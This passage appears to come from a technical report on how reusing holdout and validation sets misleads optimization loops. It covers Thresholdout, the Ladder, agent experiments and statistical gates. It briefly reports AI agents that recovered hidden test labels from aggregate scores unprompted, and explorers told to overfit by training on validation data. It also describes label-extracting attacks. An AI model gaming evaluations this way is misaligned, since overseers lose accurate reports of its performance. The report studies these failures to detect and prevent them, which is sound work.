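Privacy losses add up over successive replies, so Thresholdout needs a budget, B, for the number of times it detects overfitting. For a noise level σ, Dwork and colleagues show that α is at most 2B/(σn). With 10,000 items and a noise level of one percentage point, each detection adds 0.02 to α, or about two points to the limit on the average gap. Replies that return the development value don't use the budget. In theory, the number of queries can therefore grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of detections grows more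 slowly than n².

Dwork and colleagues tried Thresholdout on their simulated analyst, who had reached a holdout accuracy of 63% on pure noise. They set the threshold to 0.04 and the added noise to 0.01. An attribute's correlations in the two sets typically differed by about 0.014, so Thresholdout usually returned the development value. The analyst's choice of attributes hardly depended on the holdout, so her classifier did no better on the holdout than on fresh data. The accuracy that Thresholdout reported could still be off by up to four points, because it returns the development value whenever that is this close to the holdout value.

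In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 attributes were weakly related to the label, and the best possible classifier would have been right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the method had not hidden the real pattern. But the researchers used a lower threshold and less noise than their proof requires, and they drew the noise from a normal distribution instead of the one in the proof. The experiments show that Thresholdout can work at these settings, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover them.

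### How many accurate answers are possible?

A simpler method adds independent noise to every answer. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with a holdout of n examples, this can keep about n² adaptively chosen averages accurate, compared with about n when exact averages are released, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also describe a method that can answer exponentially many queries, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes in the data.

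In the worst case, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than about n² queries from a holdout of n examples. Hardt and Ullman proved a limit of this kind, and Steinke and Ullman (2014) established the n² limit in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*. Both results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and assume an opponent who knows the data's true distribution and bases each query on earlier answers.

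The Ladder is efficient, and its error grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. Blum and Hardt explain that this doesn't contradict the hardness results, because those apply to methods that must estimate every candidate's accuracy. The Ladder estimates only the best accuracy so far, so its output may not show how a poor candidate did. In the example above, it returned 72% for a submission that had scored 65%, which its guarantee allows.

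For a holdout of n = 10,000 items, the theoretical limit of n² is 100 million queries, which few loops will come near. The constants in the proofs restrict practical use at far fewer queries.

### Comparing release rules under attack

In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) study how to reward an AI agent for improving on a fixed hidden test, which they call a sealed audit. They tested several rules for releasing scores against the same simulated attacker, which made 8,000 queries to a hidden test of 200 items and used the returned scores to choose its next update. They measured performance by log-loss, capped at about 4.6 per item, and repeated the attack with 20 random seeds. The false gain is the improvement on the reused test minus the improvement on fresh items.

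| Release rule | What the optimizer receives | False gain in log-loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | The full score for every query | 3.24 | Many small gains add up |
| Fresh subsample | A score on a new random part of the test | 1.37 | Sampling noise averages out over many queries |
| Rounding | A coarse score for every query | 0.00 | The optimizer can reuse a rounding boundary |
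| Ladder | A new score after a clear improvement | 0.00 | It hides small improvements, and extra accounts weaken it |
| One-shot release | One score only | 0.00 | It can't guide the loop |
| Added noise | A noisy score for every query | Not tested | Repeated queries can average out the noise |
| Cap on queries | Exact scores until the limit | Not tested | Some exploits need few queries |

Mittal and Gupta count the attack as successful if the false gain exceeds 1.64, which is twice the largest sampling error they allow for a single score. By this measure, the attacker succeeded in all 20 runs with exact scores and failed in every run with the other four rules. But with fresh subsamples, the attacker still achieved 42% of the false gain it achieved with exact scores, so overfitting can occur even when the gain stays below the threshold.

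The random-guess attack does better against rounding than some other attacks would. An attacker that makes small changes gets no signal if rounding hides their effect, and may stop making progress. The random-guess attack makes large, independent changes, and on 200 items it still works if each returned score is within about seven percentage points of the exact accuracy. Because the simulation covers only one kind of attacker, it doesn't show how these rules rank in general. It also doesn't measure how much each rule would slow down an honest optimizer.

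A larger test also stopped the attack. With exact scores, the attacker succeeded in all 20 runs on tests of up to 800 items but in none on tests of 3,200 or more. Mittal and Gupta attribute this to the size of the test relative to the number of queries.

### Does a complicated rule beat fresh data?

The simplest alternative to these rules is the standard remedy, *sample splitting*, which uses a new part of the holdout for each query. The table gives guaranteed 95% margins, in percentage points, for a total of 10,000 items. The Ladder figures come from Zheng's formula with the best step size for each column. They apply to the published best score, while the other rows apply to every candidate's holdout score.

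| What the grader does | 10 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores candidates fixed in advance | ±1.7 | ±2.0 | ±2.3 |
| Returns exact scores on the same items | ±6.6 | ±21 | None |
| Returns exact scores on new items each time | ±5.5 | ±20 | None |
| Uses the Ladder | ±9 | ±11 | ±12 |
| Returns one yes or no per query | ±2.3 | ±6.0 | ±19 |

Sample splitting does better than the Ladder for ten queries but worse for 100. With 1,000 queries, each part would contain only ten items, too few for a useful score.

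Exact scores on the same items appear to be about as reliable as sample splitting, but their errors have different causes. Splitting 10,000 items across 100 queries leaves 100 for each, so every score has a standard error of up to five points. Reusing all 10,000 items keeps the ordinary standard error at half a point or less, and only an optimizer that exploits the feedback can push the score far from the truth. A loop that doesn't exploit the feedback may therefore get much more accurate scores by reusing the holdout, although nobody can guarantee this in advance.

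Thresholdout's proven guarantee requires far more data. Suppose a designer wants all replies to 1,000 queries to be within ten points of the truth with 95% probability, and allows ten cases of overfitting. This takes about 17 million holdout items with the constants in the theorem by Dwork and colleagues. Sample splitting would need about 530 items per query, or 530,000 in total. For a million queries and the same ten cases, Thresholdout would need 28 million items and splitting would need 875 million. Thresholdout therefore needs less data than splitting only at a scale that few projects reach.

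Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found the same pattern in the wider literature. Even after they tightened the existing bounds for added noise, the bounds beat sample splitting only when the dataset and the number of adaptive queries were both large. Better proofs can't help much in this case, because a worst-case query they designed produced errors within a factor of 2.5 of their bound on 5,000 examples, even after 50,000 queries.

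In experiments with more than 5,000 examples, Thresholdout answered all 40,000 test queries with errors of at most ten points, although the best known bounds gave no useful guarantee at that size. These queries were easier to handle than a determined attacker's would be, because most were random and only about 200 depended on earlier answers.

Rogers and colleagues propose a method called Guess and Check to turn such good behaviour into a guarantee. It splits the data into two parts and lets any method, including Thresholdout, use the first part to guess an answer and a margin of error. The grader then checks the guess against the second part, the holdout. It releases the guess if the check succeeds and a rounded holdout value if it fails. After a failure, later margins may have to be wider because the rounded value reveals more about the holdout. The guarantee comes from counting the possible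 sequences of replies, as in the description-length argument, so a long run of successful checks weakens it only slightly.

Guess and Check beat sample splitting on datasets of 2,000 or more examples. In one run with 30,000 examples, only four of 40,000 checks failed. The margins were still wide, starting at six points and growing with each failure until they reached the 17-point cap by the fourth. Each method was also tuned for this sequence of queries, so an optimizer that depends more heavily on earlier answers would probably cause more failures.

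The strongest guarantees also deprive the optimizer of useful feedback. In the table above, the best step size for the Ladder with 1,000 queries is about 12 points, but many real improvements are a point or less. Zheng estimates that a precision of one point requires a million items, ignoring constants and a logarithm. His full formula gives about 15 million for 1,000 submissions. He asks whether competition organizers with that much labelled data should let participants train on it instead.

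Even a two-point step can mislead an optimizer that discards every candidate that doesn't change the published score. It may reject five rewrites that would each add one point, because none is enough alone. If it builds each rewrite on the last, the total gain soon becomes large enough to show.

Developers can get some of the Ladder's protection without changing the grader. Blum and Hardt point out that an analyst who uses the holdout only to check whether the latest candidate is well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder. They suggest this is one reason repeated use of a holdout sometimes causes little overfitting. But the protection depends on the analyst ignoring small score differences, which a grader that returns exact scores cannot enforce. Researchers have since tested AI agents with a stricter Ladder that returns only one bit per query.

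## Do heavily reused test sets mislead in practice?

Researchers have tuned models against the same public benchmarks for years, seeing exact scores with no release rule to limit what they learn. The guarantees in the previous section offer these benchmarks almost no protection. Scoring the same models on new data directly tests whether the benchmark scores have become misleading.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

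In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet (1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10 (10 classes), following the procedures that had produced the originals. Accuracy was clearly lower on the new test sets, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over, according to the summary by Bertran, Roth and Wu in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026).

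Accuracy could fall on new images because models were overfitted to the old test set or because the new images are harder. Comparing how models rank on the two sets helps to tell these causes apart. Suppose one model gets 75% on the old test and a later model gets 80%. If researchers had gained the extra five points by fitting the old images, the later model would lose its lead on the new ones. If the new images were just harder, both models would do worse, but the later one would stay ahead. Recht and colleagues found that models mostly kept their leads, which suggests that reuse of the test set was not the main cause of the fall in accuracy.

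This argument can't rule out an error that all the models share. If every model is based on designs that researchers tuned on the old images, every score could be too high by a similar amount and the models' ranking would not change. A rebuilt test set can't fully settle this, because nobody can guarantee that the new images are exactly as hard as the old ones.

### A hundred Kaggle competitions

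Kaggle avoids most of this difficulty because its public and private items usually come from one collection. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the public rankings with the final private ones in more than a hundred competitions. According to Bertran and colleagues, it found little evidence of substantial overfitting across a broad range of competitions.

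A single competition can't reveal a small gap between public and private scores caused by overfitting. The photo-quality contest that Blum and Hardt replayed had 3,600 public and 8,400 private items. If its score were an accuracy, the difference between one submission's public and private scores would have a standard error of up to one percentage point, even without overfitting. Looking at many competitions helps because chance differences go in both directions, while overfitting favours the public score.

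Individual results can still be badly wrong, as when Whitehill fell from fourth place to 225th after recovering the public labels. He recovered them deliberately, so his result is weak evidence about ordinary participants, but it shows that the general pattern depends on how people behave.

Kaggle's rules also discourage overfitting. The private leaderboard decides the final ranking, so a participant gains nothing lasting from an inflated public score. Submission limits, such as five a day in Whitehill's contest, restrict how often participants can adjust their models in response to a score. A public benchmark with no private portion lacks both protections.

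Research on automatic tuning is less reassuring. A tuner tries many settings for a learning algorithm and keeps those with the best validation score. Cawley and Talbot warned in 2010 that this can cause overfitting as large as the differences between learning algorithms. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer reanalysed a large body of tuning results in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). According to Bertran and colleagues, they found that such overfitting was common and usually mild, but sometimes severe enough to select settings that did worse on new data than simple defaults.

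### Four explanations

Theory allows much more overfitting than the studies of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Kaggle found. Researchers have proposed four reasons, which are compatible with one another.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that realistic models make very similar predictions. When two models get the same items right, chance raises or lowers their scores equally, so picking the higher scorer doesn't favor the luckier model. If 1,000 models each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors, any two will differ on 32% of the items, with one right and the other wrong. On a test of 10,000 items, the best of the 1,000 will then score about 1.3 points too high on average. If any two differ on only 5% of the items, the excess falls to about 0.5 points. The random-guess attack is so effective partly because its submissions are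 unrelated to each other.

The number of classes also matters. Feldman and colleagues showed that the largest gain from an attack shrinks as that number grows. This may help explain why reusing ImageNet's test set has led to little overfitting, and it would lead us to expect more overfitting on yes-or-no tests. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because the AI agents that Bertran and colleagues tested on two yes-or-no tasks did not overfit those either.

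*Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) considers "natural" analysts, who use feedback as people tend to. They may give the most weight to recent results (recency bias) or stay close to where they started (anchoring bias). Their use of the scores falls between ignoring them and exploiting them as fully as an attacker could. The worst attacks require recording every score and combining them all at the end. People rarely work like this, but an AI agent that logs every experiment easily could.

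The fourth explanation is that the winning model may have a short description. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) proposes estimating overfitting from the length of the description that an informed but unbiased referee would need to rebuild the model. The referee knows the field but nothing that could have leaked from the test set since its release. If the description is short, the model can't contain much information about the test items, however many scores its developers received. Under the description-length bound from the previous section, a 500-bit description gives a margin of ±5.9 percentage points on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. Counting the bits in 10,000 exact scores instead would give no useful limit.

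| Explanation | Why overfitting stays small | Where to expect trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Similar predictions | Candidates share most of their luck | Candidates with unrelated errors |
| Many classes | Lucky guesses are rare | Yes-or-no tests |
| Natural analysts | People use only part of the score history | Optimizers that combine every score |
| Short descriptions | The winner contains little information about the test | Candidates fitted to particular items |

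### Can a fresh agent rebuild the winner from 32 tokens?

An unbiased human referee is hard to find because most experts know which methods have done well on famous benchmarks. An AI agent can start with no memory of an earlier run beyond what its prompt contains. Bertran and colleagues used this to test the short-description explanation directly.

The researchers chose eight datasets. Five were for classification: census records, synthetic gene-expression data, the sentiment of sentences, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The other three were for generating images, modelling English text and predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. Each dataset had a training set, a validation set (a scored holdout, in this report's terms) and a holdout (a final holdout). Each validation set had between 5,000 and 50,000 items, except the one for modelling English text, which the researchers measured in tokens.

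The experiment had three stages, each carried out by a Claude Opus agent:

1. An *explorer* edited a training script, trained a model and received its validation score, repeating this for up to several hundred rounds.
2. A *compressor* read the explorer's logs and code and described the winning strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. A fresh *reproducer* received only this description, the training data and some starter code. It had to build the model without tuning it.

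The researchers kept the validation examples out of the explorer's workspace, so it could not study them or choose an answer for each one. The reproducer could not request a validation score. During compression, other agents checked the description for gaps and tried writing code from it, but the reproducer never received their work.

On all eight datasets, the explorers' validation and holdout results stayed close throughout the search, so the explorers did not visibly overfit. The researchers then tried to reproduce 41 checkpoints, the points at which an explorer had set a new validation record. Reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, on 38 of the 41, with either 32 or 64 tokens. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10.

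The descriptions relied heavily on shared knowledge. One for the sentiment task named a standard pretrained model, an optimizer and a few settings. One for the text task used abbreviations that few people outside the field could read. In a separate test on the text task, the explorer had made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults, and five reproducers tried descriptions of each length. Performance held steady with descriptions as short as 16 tokens. It dropped sharply at eight tokens, when the description no longer included the batch size and two details of the network's design.

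The 5% criterion makes some of these successes less impressive. On the sentiment task, reproducers given an empty description averaged 91.1% on the holdout. The final model in a related run on the same task had a validation accuracy of 94.3%, so the passing mark would be 89.5%, and a reproducer could have passed without any description. The same is true of the census task, where an empty description gave 79.2% and the passing mark was about 77.8%. The gene-expression task is a better test, because an empty description gave only 61.8% while the final model in the related run reached 74.9%. All four of that task's checkpoints passed with 32 tokens.

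### One bit per query

In a second set of runs, Bertran and colleagues limited the explorer's feedback to one bit per model, indicating whether the model had beaten the previous best. Across three runs per dataset, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout as those given numerical scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets.

The researchers suggest that useful validation feedback is mostly coarse, because the agent often chooses between strategies that perform very differently. The explorer may also have lost little from one-bit feedback because it had the labelled training data and could set part of it aside to calculate exact scores. An optimizer without labelled data of its own might lose more.

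Unlike Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which requires an improvement of a certain size, this version reports any improvement, however small. An attacker who could change one prediction at a time would learn a label from each reply. The protection comes from limits the researchers fixed in advance: at most 50 queries and at most seven improvements, counting the first model as one.

These limits allow a precise guarantee. By the time of the j-th improvement, the explorer has received no more information than the positions of the earlier improvements in the sequence. The first query always counts as an improvement, so with a limit of T queries there are at most

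N = C(T − 1, j − 1)

ways to place the remaining j − 1. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If the designers divide an error probability of 0.05 equally among the seven possible improvements, the margin for the j-th is

ε = √(ln(2N · 7 / 0.05) / (2n)).

For 5,000 validation items, the margin is ±2.4 points for the first model (N = 1) and ±4.7 points for the seventh (N = C(49, 6), or about 14 million). All seven margins hold at once with at least 95% probability. If the grader gave 50 replies with no limit on improvements, the earlier counting formula would give a margin of about ±6 points.

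The margins can be smaller for accuracies far from 50%, because the results vary less. On CIFAR-10, the final model scored 93.9% on 5,000 validation items. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±4.7 points, while a sharper bound for right-or-wrong results puts the true accuracy between 2.5 points below the score and 2.0 points above it. Across the five classification tasks, the sharper margins ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points. Validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, and all the differences were within the margins.

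Some of these intervals did not overlap, so the best models' advantage over some of the earlier ones was not just luck on the validation items. Such a statistical guarantee is unusual for a loop that has reused its holdout dozens of times.

### What is proved and what is only observed

The guarantee for one-bit feedback applies to the explorer's own models. It requires validation items drawn independently from the population of interest, limits fixed before the run, and no other source of information about those items. A language model that memorized part of a public dataset during training would violate the last condition. Bertran and colleagues reduced this risk by forbidding pretrained models on ImageNet. They also point out that the explorers improved gradually instead of starting at their best. They acknowledge that neither settles the matter and that datasets newer than the agent would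 be a better test.

The guarantee for short descriptions covers only the reproducer's model. If that model performs as well as the explorer's, the explorer's strategy was probably simple, but this doesn't prove that the explorer's own score is accurate. The proven margin is also wide. For a 32-token description and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it is ±19.6 points with 5,000 validation items and ±6.2 points with 50,000. The proof treats every 32-token string as equally likely, although most are gibberish. A better measure would give likely descriptions shorter codes, but the researchers leave open how to construct such a measure.

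No theorem explains why the explorers with numerical scores did not overfit. That result comes from experiments with one family of agents, neutral instructions and fairly large validation sets.

### What happened when the agents tried to overfit

If short descriptions explain the lack of overfitting, a gain specific to the validation items should disappear when a fresh agent tries to reproduce it. To test this, the researchers told explorers to maximize the validation score by any means and gave them the validation examples with labels. They also made some tasks easier to overfit. For example, CIFAR-10 had only 200 validation images, and 10% of its training and validation labels were wrong.

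The explorers overfitted by training on the validation data in various ways. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducers received descriptions of up to 128 tokens, twice the longest in the main experiment. The researchers flagged a checkpoint if the explorer's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
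|---|---|---|
| Overfitted by more than 10% | 38 | 0 |
| Other checkpoints | 6 | 58 |

The test caught every overfitted checkpoint and wrongly flagged six of the other 64 (9%). The main experiment had a similar false alarm rate. Three of its 41 checkpoints failed to reproduce but showed no sign of overfitting.

This kind of overfitting was easy to catch. The explorer's advantage came from training on data that the reproducer didn't have, and the reproducer had instructions to ignore any mention of validation data. Selection on noise usually produces much smaller gains. On 5,000 items, the best of 1,000 models that all have a true accuracy of 80% would score about 1.8 points above its true accuracy. The test allows a difference of about four points at 80% accuracy, so it would probably miss this gain.

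### A search that fitted six models

A little feedback can be enough to overfit, as a search for a cheaper benchmark shows. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (2026), Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues study agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Testing these agents is expensive, so the researchers wanted to estimate an agent's score on a full benchmark from a small subset of its tasks.

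The researchers asked a coding agent to find a good method for selecting 32 of 107 tasks from the benchmark OSWorld2 and predicting a model's full score from them. The agent received six models' results on the 107 tasks. Software fitted each method to five models, measured its error on the sixth, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. The agent received the average error and revised its method. The researchers separately tested each method on a seventh model, whose results they had withheld.

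Across 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. If the researchers had relied on the validation error, they would have concluded that the problem was solved.

The relevant sample was the six models, not the 107 tasks, because the question was how well a method would work on a new model. There are about 2 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, and many of them will match six models closely by chance. Leaving one model out during fitting did not prevent this, because the coding agent had the results of all six when it wrote the method. By this report's definition, the six models were a development set.

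The result on the held-out model shows that a nearly perfect validation score can come with no improvement on a new model. With only one held-out model, we can't tell whether the final method was slightly better or worse than the first.

The researchers' own selection method gives a milder reason for caution. They developed it through repeated leave-one-out tests, using nine models for the original OSWorld benchmark. To guard against a lucky choice of size, they required the ranking of models to remain accurate with one task more or fewer. The rankings passed this check at 50 tasks, but the error was less stable. They report an average error of 2.16 points with 50 tasks, 4.36 with 49 and 4.21 with 51. Random selections of 50 tasks balanced by difficulty had an average error of 4.02, so the method's advantage at 50 may be largely luck.

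### Evolved programs on private tests

In evolutionary code search, a common kind of optimization loop, a language model edits programs, a grader scores them, and the search builds on those that do well. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined records of 100-round runs from four such systems. Part of their data comes from ten programming problems set by the Japanese contest site AtCoder, where a program earns points for the quality of its solutions.

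The searches used public scores, and the researchers later scored the record-setting programs on the private tests that AtCoder uses for judging. For each of 30 combinations of system and problem, they compared the starting program with the one that had the best public score at the end.

| System | Combinations scored | Private score rose | Private score fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
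| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The private score fell in nine of the 30 combinations even though the public score had risen. The paper's text says that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but by these counts three were above that level. Six of the nine falls were no more than 200 AtCoder rating points, including one of three points and one of a single point. The other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points.

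This is a strict measure of harm, because a program can have a large overfitting gap and still do better on the private tests than the program it started from. A fall means the search left the user worse off. The large falls need not come from fitting noise, though, since a program that crashes or runs out of time on some private cases could also lose many points.

Results varied widely on the same problem. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private rating points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. On another, three of the four systems lost points. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the choice of problem predicted overfitting better than the choice of system, but this pattern is tentative because each problem had at most four runs.

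They also tested how much a record depends on one lucky program. For each of 36 record-setting programs, they reran the prompt that had produced it ten times. The new programs almost always ran, and their median score was 76% of the original. Part of a typical record therefore came from a lucky sample from the language model, although reruns for one circle-packing program scored about as well as the original. This luck differs from overfitting because a lucky program may be truly better, but a private test is needed to find out whether it is.

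### Good results from a hundred examples

Small datasets don't always lead to failure. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026) describes RoboPhD, which evolves programs that call language models. It used 100 training examples on DS-1000, a test of data-science coding, and 66 on PaperFindingBench, a test of finding scientific papers. The agent that wrote new programs could read the competing programs' code and their results on individual examples, so these examples were a development set.

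After the runs, the research institute Ai2 scored the chosen programs with its official evaluation on examples that the search had not used. On 900 coding problems, the best program scored 87.3%, and the best entry from anyone else scored 84.9%. On 267 paper searches, the corresponding scores were 0.501 and 0.433 out of 1. Borthwick submitted nine programs to one leaderboard and eight to the other, so his best scores benefit slightly from selection. The coding lead is only about twice the standard error of the top score. Even so, programs that had mainly memorized the 66 or 100 examples used in the search would not have come first on hundreds of new ones.

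RoboPhD's procedure makes it less likely that a program is selected because of luck. Each round draws a new random batch of 14 or 20 examples and compares three programs on it: the last winner, a new program and one of the other leaders. A program's rating depends on its wins over several batches, so one lucky batch counts for less. The search is also short. A run on PaperFindingBench used about 600 evaluations, or roughly 14 rounds if each evaluation means one program on one example.

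The short-description explanation can still apply to the finished programs, which had between about 300 and 2,800 lines, because what matters is how much of a program depends on the examples. A language model can use general knowledge to write a long routine for searching papers, and that code contains no information about the 66 queries. Code that copied the answers to those queries would be far shorter but useless on new queries.

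### What separates the benign cases from the bad ones

The number of queries predicts little about whether a reused test set will mislead. Bertran and colleagues gave explorers several hundred scores without visible harm, while in a study by Aggarwal and colleagues all of the apparent gain disappeared after 34 methods were tried.

| Case | Data behind the score | What the optimizer received | Result on unseen data |
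|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explorers | Mostly 5,000 to 50,000 items | Total scores or one bit | Close to the validation result |
| Explorers told to overfit | As few as 200 items | All items and labels | More than 10% worse at 38 of 102 checkpoints |
| Search for task-selection methods | Six models | All results and an average error | No improvement |
| Evolved AtCoder programs | Public test cases | Public scores | Worse than the start in 9 of 30 cases |
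| RoboPhD | 66 or 100 examples | Results on individual examples | Top leaderboard scores |

The amount of independent data matters more. Selection has little noise to exploit in a validation set with thousands of items, but a great deal when there are only six models. Designers can easily count the wrong unit, as with the 107 tasks. The right unit is whatever the result should generalize to, such as new images, users or models.

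The explorers' good results also differ from their bad ones in whether the explorers could see the validation examples. An explorer without them could raise its score only by luck or by finding a better way to learn from the training data, while an explorer with them could train on the answers. RoboPhD's optimizer also had full access to its examples, but its program had to work on the next random batch. The search for task-selection methods had no similar requirement, since the same six models determined every score.

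Whether a reused test set misleads also depends on the optimizer's behaviour. The historical studies describe people who mostly wanted better models, so they can't guarantee that other optimizers will behave the same way. The Claude agents at Anthropic that recovered five hidden labels received only total scores, and nobody had told them to cheat. Unlike the explorers, they had the test inputs and submitted a prediction for each one.

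An optimization loop that is harmless at first can become harmful as real improvements run out. Early in a search, a better model may gain five or ten points, far more than noise can produce on thousands of items. At 94% accuracy on 5,000 items, the standard error is about a third of a point. Once most changes are worth a tenth of a point or less, the loop selects changes largely by chance, even if the optimizer behaves exactly as it did at the start.

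## How large should a holdout be, and when is it used up?

Suppose a candidate gets 80% right on 19 held-out items. The standard error of that score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 19), or 9.2 points, so its 95% interval is about ±18 points. Hoeffding's inequality gave ±31 points for the same number of items because it has to hold at every possible accuracy. An exact calculation for 15 right answers out of 19 gives a 95% interval of 54% to 94%.

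In a holdout of four to eight items, each item moves the score by 12 to 25 points, and even a perfect score is weak evidence of high accuracy. At 95% confidence, a candidate that gets eight out of eight right may have a true accuracy as low as 69%. For four out of four, the lower limit is 47%.

### Testing a claim made from 19 cases

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* bases its claim of generalization solely on PROCTOR's gains of 11.1 points on 81 development cases and 10.5 on 19 held-out ones. These gains agree less precisely than they appear to, because a score on 19 cases can only move in steps of 5.3 points. The held-out gain of 10.5 is a net gain of two cases, which is the closest possible value to 11.1.

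A *sign test* estimates how easily chance could produce the two-case gain. It ignores every item whose result stayed the same and calculates how often coin flips would split the changed items at least as unevenly in the same direction. The most favourable possibility for PROCTOR is that two held-out cases went from wrong to right and none went the other way, which coin flips would produce one time in four. If four or six cases changed, a net gain of at least two would happen by chance about one time in three. Rerunning an unchanged suite also typically moved its result by up to one case, so noise between runs could account for half of the gain.

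The result could come from a prompt that generalizes fully or from one that doesn't generalize at all. The paper claims no statistical significance for its single-run figures. Six improvements and no losses would have been fairly convincing, since six coin flips all land the same way only 3% of the time. At a gain of 11 points, a holdout would need about 55 cases to produce six improvements.

The same project also shows that results on a small set can be misleading. The developers used 15 software directories to tune the prompt for an LLM that rates code quality, until its scores matched the reference labels on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched only 51.9%. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because engineers had labelled the 15 directories and a calibrated model had labelled the other 39.

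### Gates that admit almost everything

Some loops use a holdout as a gate, accepting a change only if the held-out score improves, or at least does not fall. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes such a loop for an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. An LLM studies the agent's failures on 50 development questions and proposes a repair, usually an addition to the agent's instructions. If the repair helps on those 50 questions, the loop tests it on 100 held-out ones and keeps it unless accuracy falls.

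Nakajima ran the loop on five random splits of the same 500 questions. In four runs, held-out accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points. In the fifth (random seed 101), the loop accepted five changes to the instructions and one to the agent's search method, and held-out accuracy rose from 78% to 79%. The table shows a two-sided sign test on the five instruction changes.

| Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain | Probability under coin flips | Passes a two-point threshold |
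|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 1.00 | No |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | +7 | 0.065 | Yes |
| 3 | 13 | 4 | +9 | 0.049 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | No |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 1.00 | No |

The second and third changes probably helped, although neither result would be statistically significant after correcting for five tests. The results for the other three are indistinguishable from chance, but those changes passed the gate because it required only that accuracy not fall.

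The gains in the table add up to 18 points, but the whole run gained only one. Nakajima describes each pair of counts as a comparison with the version just before the change, and attributes the mismatch to noise between runs and to later changes that reworked the same questions. But the last pair, 7 and 6, is also the overall result for the run. The same is true of the most successful run, with seed 5, where the last pair was 11 and 1 and the score rose from 78% to 88% overall. The counts would be easier to explain as comparisons with the starting version. If so, the fourth change erased a nine-point gain, and the gate accepted it because the score had not fallen below its starting level. A gate has to compare each candidate with the version it would replace, on the same items.

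Either way, Nakajima's suggested threshold of two points would have rejected changes 1, 4 and 5. He also proposes ending the run once accepted changes stop producing gains larger than the noise, and predicts that this rule would have stopped the run after the third change, with the score up nine points. The rule should not end the run at the first failure to reach two points, because that would have stopped this run at change 1 and missed both useful changes. Stopping after two failures in a row would have ended it after change 5 and kept the version from change 3. This reconstruction is approximate, since rejecting the first change would have altered what the LLM proposed next.

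A two-point threshold is still lenient on 100 questions. Suppose a useless change alters 13 answers, each equally likely to get better or worse. The change has a 50% chance of passing a gate that only requires the score not to fall, and a 29% chance of passing the two-point threshold. If the loop tries ten such changes, at least one will almost certainly pass. Requiring ten improvements against three losses would cut the chance for each useless change to about 5%, but a test that strict would also reject some good changes. In the run with seed 5, the second accepted change fixed six answers and broke one, which would narrowly fail a test at the 5% level.

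The gate accounted for few of the rejections in these experiments. Of the 44 repairs that the LLM wrote across the five runs, 27 failed on the development questions and one failed an automatic code check. The other 16 reached the holdout, where the gate rejected two.

Heavy reuse was not the main problem either, because most of the uncertainty existed before the first query. In the run with seed 101, seven repairs reached the holdout, so the gate returned seven yes-or-no answers. By the bit-counting formula given earlier, those answers widen the guaranteed margin on 100 items from ±14 points to ±21.

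### How many items a gate needs

The size of a gate's holdout depends on the smallest gain it has to recognize and on how many answers a typical change alters. If a change alters a share d of the answers and produces a true gain of g, the number of items needed is roughly

n = 7.84 · (d − g²) / g².

With this constant, a real gain has an 80% chance of passing a two-sided test at the 5% level. The table uses 12% for d because the first and final versions in Nakajima's five runs differed on 9 to 13 of the 100 held-out questions.

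| True gain | Held-out items needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | About 90 |
| 5 points | About 370 |
| 2 points | About 2,300 |
| 1 point | About 9,400 |

Nakajima's 100 questions were therefore enough to detect a gain of about ten points. These figures apply to one test of one change. A loop that tests many changes needs a stricter significance level, which requires more items.

A loop can also use development data to decide when to stop, without touching the holdout. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, used an automatic loop to revise one of three prompts that extract facts from hospital discharge notes. The loop was set to stop after five iterations, after two iterations in a row without improvement, after an iteration that improved the result by less than two points, or once no remaining group of disagreements exceeded 50 cases. It ran for two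 iterations on 150 development notes and reduced the disagreements it targeted from 547 to 75. Murin then opened a separate holdout of 150 notes once and made no further changes. The study had no human labels, so the holdout measured how well the prompts agreed with one another, not whether the facts they extracted were correct.

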